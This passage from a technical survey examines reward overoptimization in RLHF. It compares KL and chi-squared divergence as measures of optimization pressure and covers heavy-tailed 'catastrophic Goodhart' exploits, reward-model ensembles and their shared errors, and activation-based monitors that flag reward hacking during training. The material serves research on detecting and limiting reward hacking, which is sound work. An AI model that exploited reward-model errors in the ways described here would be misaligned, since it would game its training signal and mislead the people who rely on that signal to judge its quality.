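Gao and colleagues' PPO law, with win rate in place of gold reward, fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in the square root of KL, which differs from their best-of-N law only by a constant, fitted about as well as the PPO law. The experiment therefore supports using the square root of KL as the variable more than it supports either law.

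The location of the peak was less stable. Under the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL than the larger ones and its performance started to decline almost immediately, while the performance of the largest model trained with IPO hardly declined at all. Size may have mattered more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments because a policy trained this way is also its own reward model, so a larger policy is also a better reward model. Under weak KL constraints, most runs of the largest model performed best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, so a developer who evaluated only the final model would have missed the peak.

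*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) tests whether KL predicts overoptimization in simulated robot tasks. Its planner proposes 256 variations on the plan of a policy copied from recorded behaviour, scores each with a reward model learned from preferences, and acts on a weighted average. The weights are usually proportional to exp(score/temperature), an exponential tilt over the proposals. Within each task, a single quadratic curve in √KL explained between 79% and 99% of the variance in true reward, but the curves differed greatly between tasks. On two walking tasks, true reward peaked at about 1.0 and 1.4 nats of KL. With a reward model trained on 500 comparisons, true reward fell from the start when the robot had to open a drawer or slide a plate. It rose throughout when the robot had to open a window.

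Bakshi and Bose also work out how steeply each curve should start. For a small movement along the tilt,

gain in true reward ≈ ρ · σ · √(2·KL)

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward among the reference policy's responses and ρ is the correlation between proxy and true reward among them. With ρ = 0.8, moving 0.02 nats gains 0.16 standard deviations. The formula came within 6% of the measured slope in eleven of thirteen settings. KL therefore needs a second number, ρ, before it can predict even the direction of the curve, and accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't supply it. One reward model for the drawer task ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with true reward among the planner's proposals.

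### Movement unrelated to the reward

A policy can also change for reasons other than the reward, and KL includes those changes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives an example with three equally likely responses of equal quality, where the reward model scores the second response one point too high. One policy changes the probabilities to 70%, 15% and 15%, which lowers the average overestimate from 0.33 points to 0.15 with a KL of 0.280 nats. Another exploits the error by changing them to 33%, 40% and 27%, which raises the average overestimate to 0.40 with a KL of only 0.013 nats, about a twentieth of the first policy's.

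PPO reaches a higher KL than best-of-N for the same proxy gain, probably because of this kind of movement. A KL limit in nats found with best-of-N therefore can't be reused for PPO.

KL does limit the harm from reward errors if those errors are bounded. The same paper shows that if all the errors lie within a range of M points, the average error can grow by at most M·√(KL/2). This bound is a tenth of M at 0.02 nats and reaches M at 2 nats. The average error can never change by more than M, so the bound is useful only when KL is small.

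### Rare responses made common

KL averages the logarithm of the density ratio, and logarithms grow slowly. Suppose the reference policy gives some response a probability of one in a billion, and the reward model wrongly scores it very highly. An optimized policy returns it 10% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its KL is

0.1 · ln(0.1 / 10⁻⁹) + 0.9 · ln 0.9 = 1.84 − 0.09 = 1.75 nats

Best-of-16 has a slightly higher KL, 1.84 nats, but it makes no response more than 16 times as likely, so it would return this response at most 16 times in a billion. The two policies would have almost the same horizontal position on a graph with KL on that axis, although the other policy gives a bad answer to one in ten prompts.

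The KL divergence needed to return the exploit 10% of the time grows slowly as the exploit becomes rarer. Lowering its probability under the reference policy from one in a billion to one in a trillion adds only 0.69 nats.

A KL penalty doesn't necessarily prevent such a policy. If every other response scores zero, the exponential tilt returns the one-in-a-billion response 10% of the time once its score reaches 18.5·β, which is 9.3 points at β = 0.5 and 1.9 points at β = 0.1. A policy in training would almost never sample a response this rare, but it could learn to produce it in stages, for example if the exploit combines three features that each occur once in a thousand responses and each raise the score on their own.

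### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The exploit requires even less KL divergence if errors can keep growing as responses get rarer. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward has a heavy upper tail under the reference policy, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence. A tail is heavy here if the probability of a score above x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t.

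Their construction raises the total probability of scores above a high threshold. Suppose the probability of a score above x is 1/x³ for x ≥ 1. Raising the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds about 15 points to the average proxy reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of scores above a million to 1 in 100,000 also adds about 15 points, with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the scores were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a 15-point gain would require a KL divergence of at least 150 nats.

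Kwa and colleagues prove that if true reward has a light tail, so that the proxy reward's heavy tail comes from errors, the possible gain in true reward shrinks to zero as the KL does. The exponential tilt is undefined with a heavy tail, because its normalizing constant is infinite for every β. The theorem shows that policies with high proxy reward and small KL exist, but it does not establish whether training would find them.

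The opposite result needs stronger conditions. If errors and true reward are independent and light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, then the optimum of the KL-penalized objective reaches arbitrarily high true reward as β approaches zero.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and, with Starling, 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that the evidence was ambiguous for Starling's scores on random tokens. They also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one was so unlikely that returning it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points.

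So these reward models didn't appear to meet the condition for catastrophic failure, although only two were tested and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. Developers can also rule out the condition by bounding the reward, as PAR does.

Light tails don't prevent ordinary overoptimization, though. Kwa and colleagues attribute the decline that Gao and colleagues measured to proxy errors that depend on response quality. In their example, true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad responses, but for those within one standard deviation of the average it has normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. Keeping only responses with a proxy reward above 1 gives a KL divergence of 0.98 nats and an average true reward of 0.74. Keeping only those above 4 raises the KL divergence to 4.0 nats and lowers the average true reward to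 0.32, because nearly all of them are mediocre responses with large positive noise. As the threshold rises further, the average true reward in this example slowly increases toward 1, although Kwa and colleagues state that it eventually returns to zero.

### Chi-squared divergence

Chi-squared divergence replaces the logarithm with a square. It is the reference policy's average of the squared density ratio, minus one:

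χ² = Σ π_ref(y) · [π(y)/π_ref(y)]² − 1

For best-of-N, the density ratio at quantile u is n·u^(n−1), and the average of its square is n²/(2n−1). Subtracting one gives the chi-squared divergence, (n−1)²/(2n−1), which is 7.3 at n = 16 and close to n/2 for large n. For the policy with the one-in-a-billion exploit, the chi-squared divergence is about 0.1²/10⁻⁹, or ten million. The two policies have similar KL divergences, but their chi-squared divergences differ by a factor of more than a million.

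The reason for using this particular measure comes from the covariance formula in the previous section. When a policy moves, its average reward error changes by the covariance, under the reference policy, between the error and the density ratio. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the density ratio's standard deviation is √χ². Therefore

growth in the proxy-gold gap ≤ σ_e · √χ²

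where σ_e is the standard deviation of the reward model's errors on the reference policy's responses. Bakshi and Bose prove that no smaller bound holds if σ_e is all that one knows about the errors. If the errors are also normally distributed, the gap can grow by at most σ_e·√(2·KL), by the same argument that limits gains in reward. The table applies both bounds with σ_e = 0.2 points.

| | Best-of-16 | Policy with the rare exploit |
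|---|---|---|
| KL (nats) | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| χ² | 7.3 | 10,000,000 |
| Largest growth in gap, normal errors (points) | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Largest growth in gap, any errors (points) | 0.54 | 632 |

The choice between KL and chi-squared depends on how wrong the reward model can be about responses practically absent from its training data. If its errors on those responses stay normal, KL is an adequate measure and the exploit is nearly harmless. If nothing limits the errors, only chi-squared gives a bound. The gap would reach 632 points only if the reward model overrated a single response by about 6,300 points. If its errors can't exceed 20 points, returning that response 10% of the time adds at most about 2 points to the gap.

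Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use chi-squared divergence to determine when optimization is safe. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with true reward under the reference policy, and they define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that leaves true reward below the reference policy's level. Reward hacking is a stricter criterion than overoptimization, since a policy past its peak true reward may still be better than the reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates their result as a lower bound on the true improvement, equal to the proxy gain minus σ·√(1−r²)·√χ², where r is the correlation and σ is the proxy's standard deviation.

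With normal scores and σ = 1, best-of-16 has a proxy gain of 1.77 and a √χ² of 2.69. If r is 0.8, the difference is 0.15, so true reward must improve. If r is 0.7, the difference is −0.15, so improvement is no longer guaranteed for best-of-16, though it still is for best-of-4. As n grows, √χ² rises roughly as √(n/2) but the proxy gain only as √(2 ln n), so for any imperfect reward model there is some n beyond which improvement is not guaranteed. True reward may well keep improving past that point.

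### Penalizing chi-squared instead of KL

A chi-squared penalty also changes which policy is optimal. If training maximizes proxy reward minus (κ/2)·χ², the best density ratio for a response with reward r is max(0, (r − t)/κ), where the constant t makes the probabilities sum to one. This ratio rises linearly with reward above t, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight of 0.05, no response can become more than 21 times as likely as under the reference policy with a chi-squared penalty, compared with e²⁰, or about 485 million, times with a KL penalty.

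*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a prompt to which the reference policy gives a safe answer, worth 0.5 points, half the time. Two rare answers each have a probability of 1/(2m), where m is the number of comparisons in the training data. One rare answer is worth 1 point, while the other and all remaining answers are worth nothing. With m = 1,000, there is a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data. In that case, the reward model has no data to distinguish the good one from the bad one.

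Suppose the reward model overrates a rare answer that is actually worthless. With β = 0.05, the exponential tilt returns that answer 96% of the time, and its expected true reward is 0.02. Adding a chi-squared penalty of the same weight reduces the answer's probability to 0.5% and raises the expected true reward to 0.497. A larger β improves the exponential tilt's expected true reward, but also puts more probability on the worthless common answers, so no value of β raises that reward above about 0.47.

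χPO makes this change to DPO by replacing ln w in the loss with w + ln w, where w is the density ratio. It guarantees that the trained policy falls short of any comparison policy by at most an amount proportional to √(C/m), where C is the comparison policy's *coverage*, its average density ratio, which equals 1 + χ². DPO's corresponding guarantee depends on the largest C among all policies the model could represent, including policies nobody wants.

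The guarantee has limited practical use because it contains a constant that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and because the best penalty weight depends on quantities that Huang and colleagues don't know how to estimate from data.

They also trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows win rates averaged over three random seeds.

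| Penalty weight | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO was much more robust to long training and weak penalties, but it didn't escape overoptimization, since it lost more than eight points between two and four passes at the higher weight. At the same penalty weight it also had a much lower KL than DPO. Its advantage may come simply from moving less, which a stronger KL penalty would also achieve. A comparison at equal KL would settle this, and Bakshi and Bose made one in their robot planner. Chi-squared and exponential weights gave similar true reward at the same √KL, so the chi-squared weights helped mainly by moving the planner less.

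Laidlaw and colleagues tested chi-squared penalties in reinforcement learning on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and RLHF. In every setting, penalizing divergence between the situations and actions of the trained policy and those of the reference policy gave higher true reward than optimizing without such a penalty. The chi-squared penalty tended to be less sensitive to its weight than the KL penalty, and it often reached higher true reward.

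### Regret bounds for best-of-N

Coverage also limits how well any method of choosing among samples can do. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures regret against a target policy with coverage C, given a reward model whose typical error on the reference policy's responses is σ_e. It shows that for any selection method, there is a case where the regret is at least ¼·σ_e·√C. Drawing more samples can't remove this loss, because it comes from the reward model's errors.

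For best-of-N with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove an upper bound on regret that, leaving out constants, is

C · ln(1/σ_e) / n + σ_e · √n

As n grows, the first term falls because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response as good as the target policy's, but the second term rises because the sample is also more likely to contain a badly overrated response. The second term is the same chi-squared bound on the gap, since χ² for best-of-N is about n/2. Balancing the two terms gives a regret proportional to σ_e^(2/3). For σ_e = 0.01, that is 0.046, compared with 0.01 for a method that matches the lower limit. Best-of-N with a well-chosen n comes close to that limit only if no response is much more likely under the target policy than under the reference policy.

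Their alternative draws n samples, uses them to find the constant t in the chi-squared optimum, and accepts a response with probability proportional to max(0, r − t). Its performance guarantee holds for all sufficiently large n, so extra samples can't push performance below a fixed level. They compared it with best-of-8,192 using Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. On school mathematics with the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to the original model, while the chi-squared method raised it by 0.9%. With the two strongest reward models, best-of-N was ahead by less than the margin of error. The comparison favours the chi-squared method because these figures use its best penalty weight but a fixed n for best-of-N.

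The case against KL depends on the assumed distribution of reward errors. Huang and colleagues argued that an exponential tilt can miss the optimal rate at every β. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) proves that if reward errors are normally distributed, soft best-of-N with temperature σ_e/√C matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. The number of samples it needs may grow exponentially as the temperature falls, so the chi-squared method keeps a computational advantage.

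### What chi-squared costs

Using chi-squared to control optimization can make it very cautious. Bakshi and Bose derive a rule that searches only as hard as the worst-case bound justifies. When they gave it the true size of the errors, it never lost true reward at any of 2,042 test states. Unrestricted search lost 1.6 to 8 standard deviations at its worst state in each setting, but it gained more on average than the rule did in ten of the thirteen settings. A deployable version of the rule estimated the errors from 100 ranked pairs of proposals. On the drawer task it scored 840, far above the 504 for ordinary hard search with a single reward model, but no better than the 852 for the planner when it averaged its proposals without a reward model.

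A more basic obstacle is measuring χ². For best-of-N, the formula gives it exactly, but for a trained policy it has to be estimated from samples. If proxy scores are normal and the policy is an exponential tilt, χ² equals e^(2·KL) − 1, which is 54 at 2 nats and 485 million at 10. At 10 nats, half of χ² comes from about one response in 260,000. A sample of a thousand responses would usually contain none of these, so the estimate would be far too low. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour and calculated the divergence from its output, but such a network can't learn to recognize behaviour that is missing from its training samples.

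Chi-squared is also even more sensitive than KL to harmless changes, because density ratios multiply over the length of a response. Suppose each response contains 20 words that the reference policy spells the British or American way with equal probability, and the optimized policy always uses the British spelling. The KL is 13.9 nats and χ² is about a million, even though the reward and quality are unchanged. In a long response, a few such habits can make a real exploit hard to detect.

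Developers can get part of the benefit from the log density ratios of individual responses, which they already compute to estimate KL. Under the policy with the rare exploit, one response in ten would have a log ratio of 18.4, whereas best-of-16 never produces one above 2.8. Every response from the policy that switched to British spelling would have a log ratio of 13.9, so someone still has to read the flagged responses to see whether anything is wrong.

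## Other measures: sample count, proxy reward, disagreement and data

KL and chi-squared divergence depend only on how the probabilities of responses have changed, regardless of their scores. Other measures are easier to obtain, such as the length of a run and the average proxy reward. With more effort, developers can also measure how much several reward models disagree, how much data the reward model learned from, and how its scores relate to human ratings.

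### Counting samples and steps

For best-of-N, n is an exact measure of pressure and takes no effort to record. It determines how high the selected responses rank under the reward model and, for long responses, the KL divergence. It doesn't indicate where gold reward will peak, because that depends on the reward model. Gui and colleagues found a reward model that did best at n = 2.

Sample count is a misleading measure of optimization pressure when each round of training builds on the last. Five rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning with best-of-4 use 20 samples per prompt but apply as much pressure as best-of-1,024. Pressure also accumulates across PPO steps, so a PPO run and a best-of-N search that sampled the same number of responses may have applied very different amounts of pressure.

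Step counts don't transfer well between training runs either. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which the hacking rate reaches 50%, and tries to predict it from runs that use less compute on the same prompts. The target run may use a larger model, a different learning rate or more samples per prompt. The prediction is a distribution of onset times, because hacking can start at different steps in repeated runs of the same recipe. A higher hacking rate at the start did not necessarily mean an earlier onset, and the same starting policy had very different onsets under different recipes. These experiments measure detectable hacks, not gold reward, but a safe number of PPO steps is likely to depend on the recipe too.

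### Proxy gain and the equivalent n

Proxy gain is the average proxy reward of the optimized policy minus that of the reference policy on the same prompts. It needs no model probabilities, and training software already logs most of the data for it. Its units are arbitrary, so it helps to divide the gain by the standard deviation of the reference policy's scores.

A more intuitive unit is the *equivalent n*, the number of samples at which best-of-N reaches the same average proxy reward as the trained policy. To find it, a developer draws a large pool of responses from the reference model for each prompt, scores them, and uses the rank weights described for best-of-N to calculate the expected best-of-n score for every n up to the pool size. The equivalent n is the one whose score matches the policy's. If the policy scores higher than the best response in the pool, the developer has to draw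 more samples or assume a shape for the score distribution. The table assumes a normal distribution.

| Proxy gain (standard deviations) | Equivalent n | KL of best-of-n (nats) | Smallest possible KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 27 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 440 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 18,000 | 8.8 | 8.0 |

Suppose a PPO policy has gained 2 standard deviations of proxy reward at a KL of 20 nats. Best-of-27 gets the same proxy reward at 2.3 nats, so the other 17.7 nats weren't needed for that gain. The excess may come from harmless changes, such as a new spelling convention, or from changes that lower quality in ways the reward model doesn't detect. The equivalent n doesn't distinguish these cases, but a large excess is a reason to read some of the policy's responses.

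The equivalent n grows so fast with the gain that, at 3 standard deviations, an error of 0.1 in the gain changes n by more than a third. The equivalent n also depends on which statistic the developer matches. Best-of-n beats a reference response with probability n/(n+1), so a developer could match win rates instead of average scores. An exponential tilt with a gain of 2 standard deviations wins 92% of the time, which gives an equivalent n of only 12. The tilt has the same average score as best-of-27 but wins less often because it keeps the full spread of scores.

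Proxy gain has predicted gold reward across methods better than KL has. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, PPO and best-of-N looked much more alike. The comparison fails when training exploits reward model errors that selection doesn't reach, as happened with formatting in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. A developer could test for this by measuring the gold reward of best-of-N at the equivalent N. If the trained policy's gold reward is clearly lower, the policy has probably learned to exploit an error that selection from its starting model doesn't.

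Within a single run, proxy gain can't be used to detect the decline in gold reward, because it rises both before and after the peak. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a recent example with rubric rewards, in which a grader checks each response against a list of criteria. A policy trained on medical questions reached its highest gold score, 31.2%, at around step 240. Proxy reward kept rising to 72%, and the gap between proxy and gold grew from 29 to 44 points, which implies a final gold score of about 28%. In a second experiment, on science questions, gold reward fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The gap was already 29 points at the medical policy's peak, so a large gap doesn't show that quality has started to fall.

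The shape of the proxy score distribution is more informative than its average, at least for best-of-N. Yano and colleagues' stopping rule compares the averages and spreads of two groups of responses, and it may stop too early when wrong answers have the higher average. Requiring the two averages to differ by at least one point cut these potentially harmful cases to 0.40% and still let the rule stop in 57% of the cases where overoptimization was possible. The rule needs many scored responses to each prompt, and nobody seems to have adapted it to a policy that changes during training.

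### Why Gaussian noise causes a shortfall but not a decline

If a reward model's only errors were independent, normally distributed noise, gold reward would keep rising, as the first section noted, and proxy gain would be a perfect measure once a developer had calibrated it. For noise that averages zero and normally distributed gold reward, Gao and colleagues give the expected gold reward of a response with a known proxy reward:

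expected gold = average gold + (proxy − average proxy) · Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(noise)]

With a gold variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the fraction is 0.8. A response that scores 3 points above average on the proxy is then expected to be 2.4 points above average in gold reward, with the other 0.6 points coming from noise. At 5 points above average, 4 points are expected to be gold reward and 1 point noise. Harder selection therefore increases the expected contributions of gold reward and noise in the same proportion.

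This proportion applies to any procedure that selects responses only by their proxy score. Best-of-16 and an exponential tilt with a very small β both have an average gold gain 0.8 times their average proxy gain. Gold reward can fall only if higher-scoring responses are at some point worse on average than lower-scoring ones, which can't happen when average gold reward plotted against proxy score is a straight line with a positive slope. Gao and colleagues show that nearly the same formula holds for other noise distributions if the noise stays within a narrow range.

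A smaller rise in gold reward than in proxy reward is therefore weak evidence that further optimization will do harm. If proxy reward has risen by 2 points and gold reward by 1, Gaussian noise with the same variance as gold reward would explain the gap, and more optimization would still help. A falling ratio of new gold gains to new proxy gains is the warning sign. Measuring that ratio requires gold labels from at least two stages of the run.

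Gao and colleagues use Manheim and Garrabrant's (2018) classification of Goodhart effects, which calls this kind of noise *regressional*. *Extremal* effects are the failures on unfamiliar responses discussed earlier. *Causal* effects occur when a feature and quality share a cause. For example, informative answers may be both longer and better, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. *Adversarial* effects occur when the policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their scaling laws may break down for models that can. A measure calibrated on today's policies could fail for the same reason.

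### Disagreement between reward models

Reward models trained on the same comparisons should agree on ordinary responses but may differ on unusual ones. If only one model overrates a response, its disagreement with the others can reveal the error. Measuring disagreement requires several reward models but no gold labels. A developer first has to put the models' scores on a common scale. Subtracting each model's average score for the prompt, or comparing rankings instead of scores, removes any constant offset between models.

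Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran an early and unusually thorough test in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each version five times for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in dialogue, and writing summaries that agree with a news article. This gave 25 reward models per task and size.

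Within each set of 25 models, accuracy on validation data had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points, but the models differed far more once optimization began. For Reddit summaries and dialogue, two models with different pretraining seeds chose different winners in best-of-16 more than half the time. When one model selected the winner, models from the same pretraining run also tended to overrate it, while models from other runs rated it much lower, so two reward models fine-tuned from the same base are a poor check on each other.

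Disagreement also grew during PPO. Every 2,000 steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell as training went on, and fell most with a weak KL penalty. Disagreement is therefore a plausible warning sign, since it rises as the policy moves toward summaries whose scores the training comparisons no longer determine.

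In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues penalized disagreement between reward models. They trained five models on the same data with different seeds and combined the scores in one of three ways: the average, the lowest score, or the average minus half the variance. If four models give a response 1 point and the fifth gives it 3, the average is 1.4, the lowest score is 1 and the penalized score is 1.08. A second response that all five models score at 1.2 would rank below the first by the average but above it by the other two rules.

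With n up to 12,500 and a quarter of the preference labels flipped, best-of-N overoptimized when it used the average but not when it used either of the two cautious rules. Final gold reward was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model, or about 30% higher with clean labels. These figures compare results at the largest n, where a single reward model may be past its peak, so they overstate the benefit to someone who can choose n well. In PPO, the cautious rules fully prevented overoptimization only with the small KL penalty mentioned earlier.

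### Errors that every reward model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion. Ensembles did help. In best-of-N on Reddit summaries with the largest reward models, averaging five models with different pretraining seeds won 90% of comparisons against the original policy's summaries. Five models with different fine-tuning seeds won 87.3%, and a single model won 85.3% on average. But with PPO, every model in an ensemble sometimes rewarded the same mistake:

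| Task | What PPO against the ensemble did |
|---|---|
| Dialogue | about half of the answers became lists, compared with 8% in the preference data |
| Reddit summaries | length doubled, and so did the longest passage copied from the post |
| News summaries | summaries became shorter and left out numbers |

The dialogue models had learned to associate lists with quality even though preferred and rejected answers contained them equally often. If all five models give a list 3 points when it deserves 1, the variance is zero and the lowest score is still 3.

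The choice of judge may explain part of the difference between the two papers. Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the ground truth, so any bias it had toward lists or length counted as quality. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and two judges. One was a larger reward model trained on the same data as the ensemble. The other, a general language model not trained on that data, showed more overoptimization in PPO. A judge trained on the same data as the ensemble probably shares some of its errors.

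Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what disagreement can and can't measure. Suppose J reward models have errors with variance σ², the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, and the developer has removed differences in the models' average scores for each prompt. Then

variance of the average error = σ² · [1 + (J−1)ρ] / J

expected disagreement = σ² · (J−1)(1−ρ) / J

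The two quantities always add up to σ². With four models, σ² = 1 and independent errors, the average has an error variance of 0.25 and the disagreement is 0.75. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the error variance rises to 0.925 and the disagreement falls to 0.075. For errors of a given size, reward models that agree more have a less accurate average.

More data of the same kind can't solve this. If every model gives a response 3 points, the response may be worth 3, or it may be worth 1 with every model overrating it by 2. The scores are the same either way, so telling the two cases apart takes outside evidence about quality. That evidence must also be accurate, because independent noise in the quality measure looks exactly like an error shared by all the reward models, as Afrin and Shihab prove.

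The error variance of the ensemble's average, v, also limits how much best-of-n can overstate the quality of the response it selects. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the overstatement is at most √(2·v·ln n) on average, leaving aside any constant offset. In the four-model example, the limit for best-of-16 is 1.18 points with independent errors and 2.26 with a correlation of 0.9.

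In an audit of real reward models, four models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. The true number may be somewhat higher, because the audit measured quality with another learned model, whose noise would look like shared error. In a second test, on school math problems with exact answers, averaging five models raised the accuracy of the selected answers by 2.8 percentage points over a single model and reduced overstatement. Penalizing disagreement gave 10.8% accuracy and the plain average gave 10.0%, a difference well within the margin of error for 120 test problems. The model writing the answers got only 3% of them right, so the test could have missed a moderate benefit.

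High disagreement is a good reason to distrust a single reward model, although the average of several may still be accurate. Low disagreement shows little and can't rule out overoptimization, because the models agree both when they are right and when they share an error.

### Signals inside the network

A reward model's internal representation of a response may show that the response is unusual even when its score looks normal. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model called InfoRM to compress each response into a representation that keeps only what predicts preferences. They then calculate the average and covariance of the reference policy's responses in this space, and measure each new response's Mahalanobis distance from that average. This distance counts a deviation more heavily in directions where the reference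 responses vary little.

If the reference representations are normally distributed, each distance corresponds to a probability of seeing one at least as large. Miao and colleagues flag responses for which this probability is below 1%, and use the flagged share to measure reward hacking during training. About 1% of the reference policy's own responses should be flagged by chance, so only an increase above that level matters. They propose stopping the run when the share rises.

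They tested the idea with four base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. Responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked were consistently much further from the reference responses than normal responses were. They didn't find this pattern in standard reward models, so a developer would need to train an InfoRM model to use this measure.

Penalizing the distance in PPO also worked better than penalizing KL. With Llama 2 and InfoRM, the distance penalty won 57% of helpfulness comparisons against the KL penalty and lost 13%, and it won 30% of harmlessness comparisons and lost 24%. This is good evidence that the distance captures something useful, but the labels came from GPT-4 checking for common kinds of hacking, so hacks that GPT-4 doesn't recognize could have gone unnoticed. Like KL, the distance could also be large for a policy that learned an unusual but better way to answer, since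 its responses would be outliers too.

The policy's hidden states are another possible signal. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly. The policy's hidden states differed clearly between groups of eight overoptimized and eight normal responses. But hidden states for the same response changed substantially over training, so a detector fitted early in a run may not work later.

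*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) detects hacking more directly, while the model writes. It uses the differences in activations between a model fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking and one fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. Such a monitor needs examples of hacking beforehand, but overoptimizing a learned reward model often produces text that is just too long or too confident, which may look quite different from those examples. All these signals detect unusual responses the policy already writes, so they are better suited to catching a decline early than to predicting it before training.

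### How much the preference data can support

The amount of preference data doesn't measure how hard a policy has optimized, but it may limit how much optimization is worthwhile. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave higher gold reward and less overoptimization, although the coefficients of their laws didn't follow a clean pattern as the data grew. One pass over four times as much data raised gold reward considerably, but four passes over the original data didn't change it. The researchers also suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on, but found only weak evidence for this.

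Aouad and colleagues derive a law for data in September 2026. In their model, gold rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, and M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses. Only a share p of these are suitable answers to a new prompt, so the data contain information about roughly 2pM candidates. No policy can do better than to pick the best of them, and the earlier bound based on KL still applies:

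gold gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min[KL, ln(1 + 2pM)])

Suppose p is 1%. With 600 comparisons, the data limit is 2.6 nats, and no policy can gain more than 2.3 standard deviations. With 300,000 comparisons, the limits are 8.7 nats and 4.2 standard deviations, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the possible gain. Doubling the data raises the data limit by at most 0.69 nats, the same KL that best-of-N adds when n doubles.

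They also prove that a suitable set of comparisons can come close to this bound. The construction takes about √(2M) responses and compares every pair, which ranks them all. For large M and KL, the two results differ by at most a factor of √2. The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

The experiment tested the data half of the law. Reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each reward model, Aouad and colleagues ran best-of-N with n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward at any n. Four formulas for how that peak grows with M fitted the smallest reward model's results as follows:

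| Peak gold reward grows in proportion to | R² |
|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 0.992 |
| ln M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they don't settle whether the logarithm should be under a square root. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, ln M only doubles, and over that range √(ln M) is nearly linear in ln M. The difference between the fits with and without the square root was not statistically significant for the smallest reward model, and with noisy labels the plain logarithm fitted slightly better, at 0.954 against 0.951. The square root fitted better for the two larger models when the labels were clean. Replacing best-of-N with an exponential tilt gave almost the same fits.

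The study's design limits what developers can learn from it. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. The gains may come from the variety of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons. They also used gold reward to find each peak, which developers usually can't do. And they trained no policies, so errors that build up over training couldn't appear.

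The theory also can't predict a decline. The proof assumes that the proxy is the best possible estimate of gold reward given the comparisons, and optimizing such an estimate harder never lowers expected gold reward. Gains level off once KL passes the data limit. In practice, gold reward often falls at some point after that, because real reward models make confident errors on unfamiliar responses. The law is therefore a guide to how much optimization is useful with a given amount of data, and gold reward may start to fall only at a higher KL.

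### Predicting human ratings at small KL

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, try to forecast the whole quality curve before any optimization. Their method, published in October 2026, needs a few hundred responses with a proxy score and at least two human ratings each. For a small movement along the exponential tilt, it predicts

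gain in human rating ≈ A·√KL + B·KL

This has the same form as the best-of-N law of Gao and colleagues, but the coefficients come from the ratings instead of a fit to optimized policies. Let z be a response's proxy score in standard deviations from the average, and h its human rating minus the average rating. Then

A = √2 · average of (h·z)

B = average of (h·z²) − ⅔ · average of (h·z) · average of (z³)

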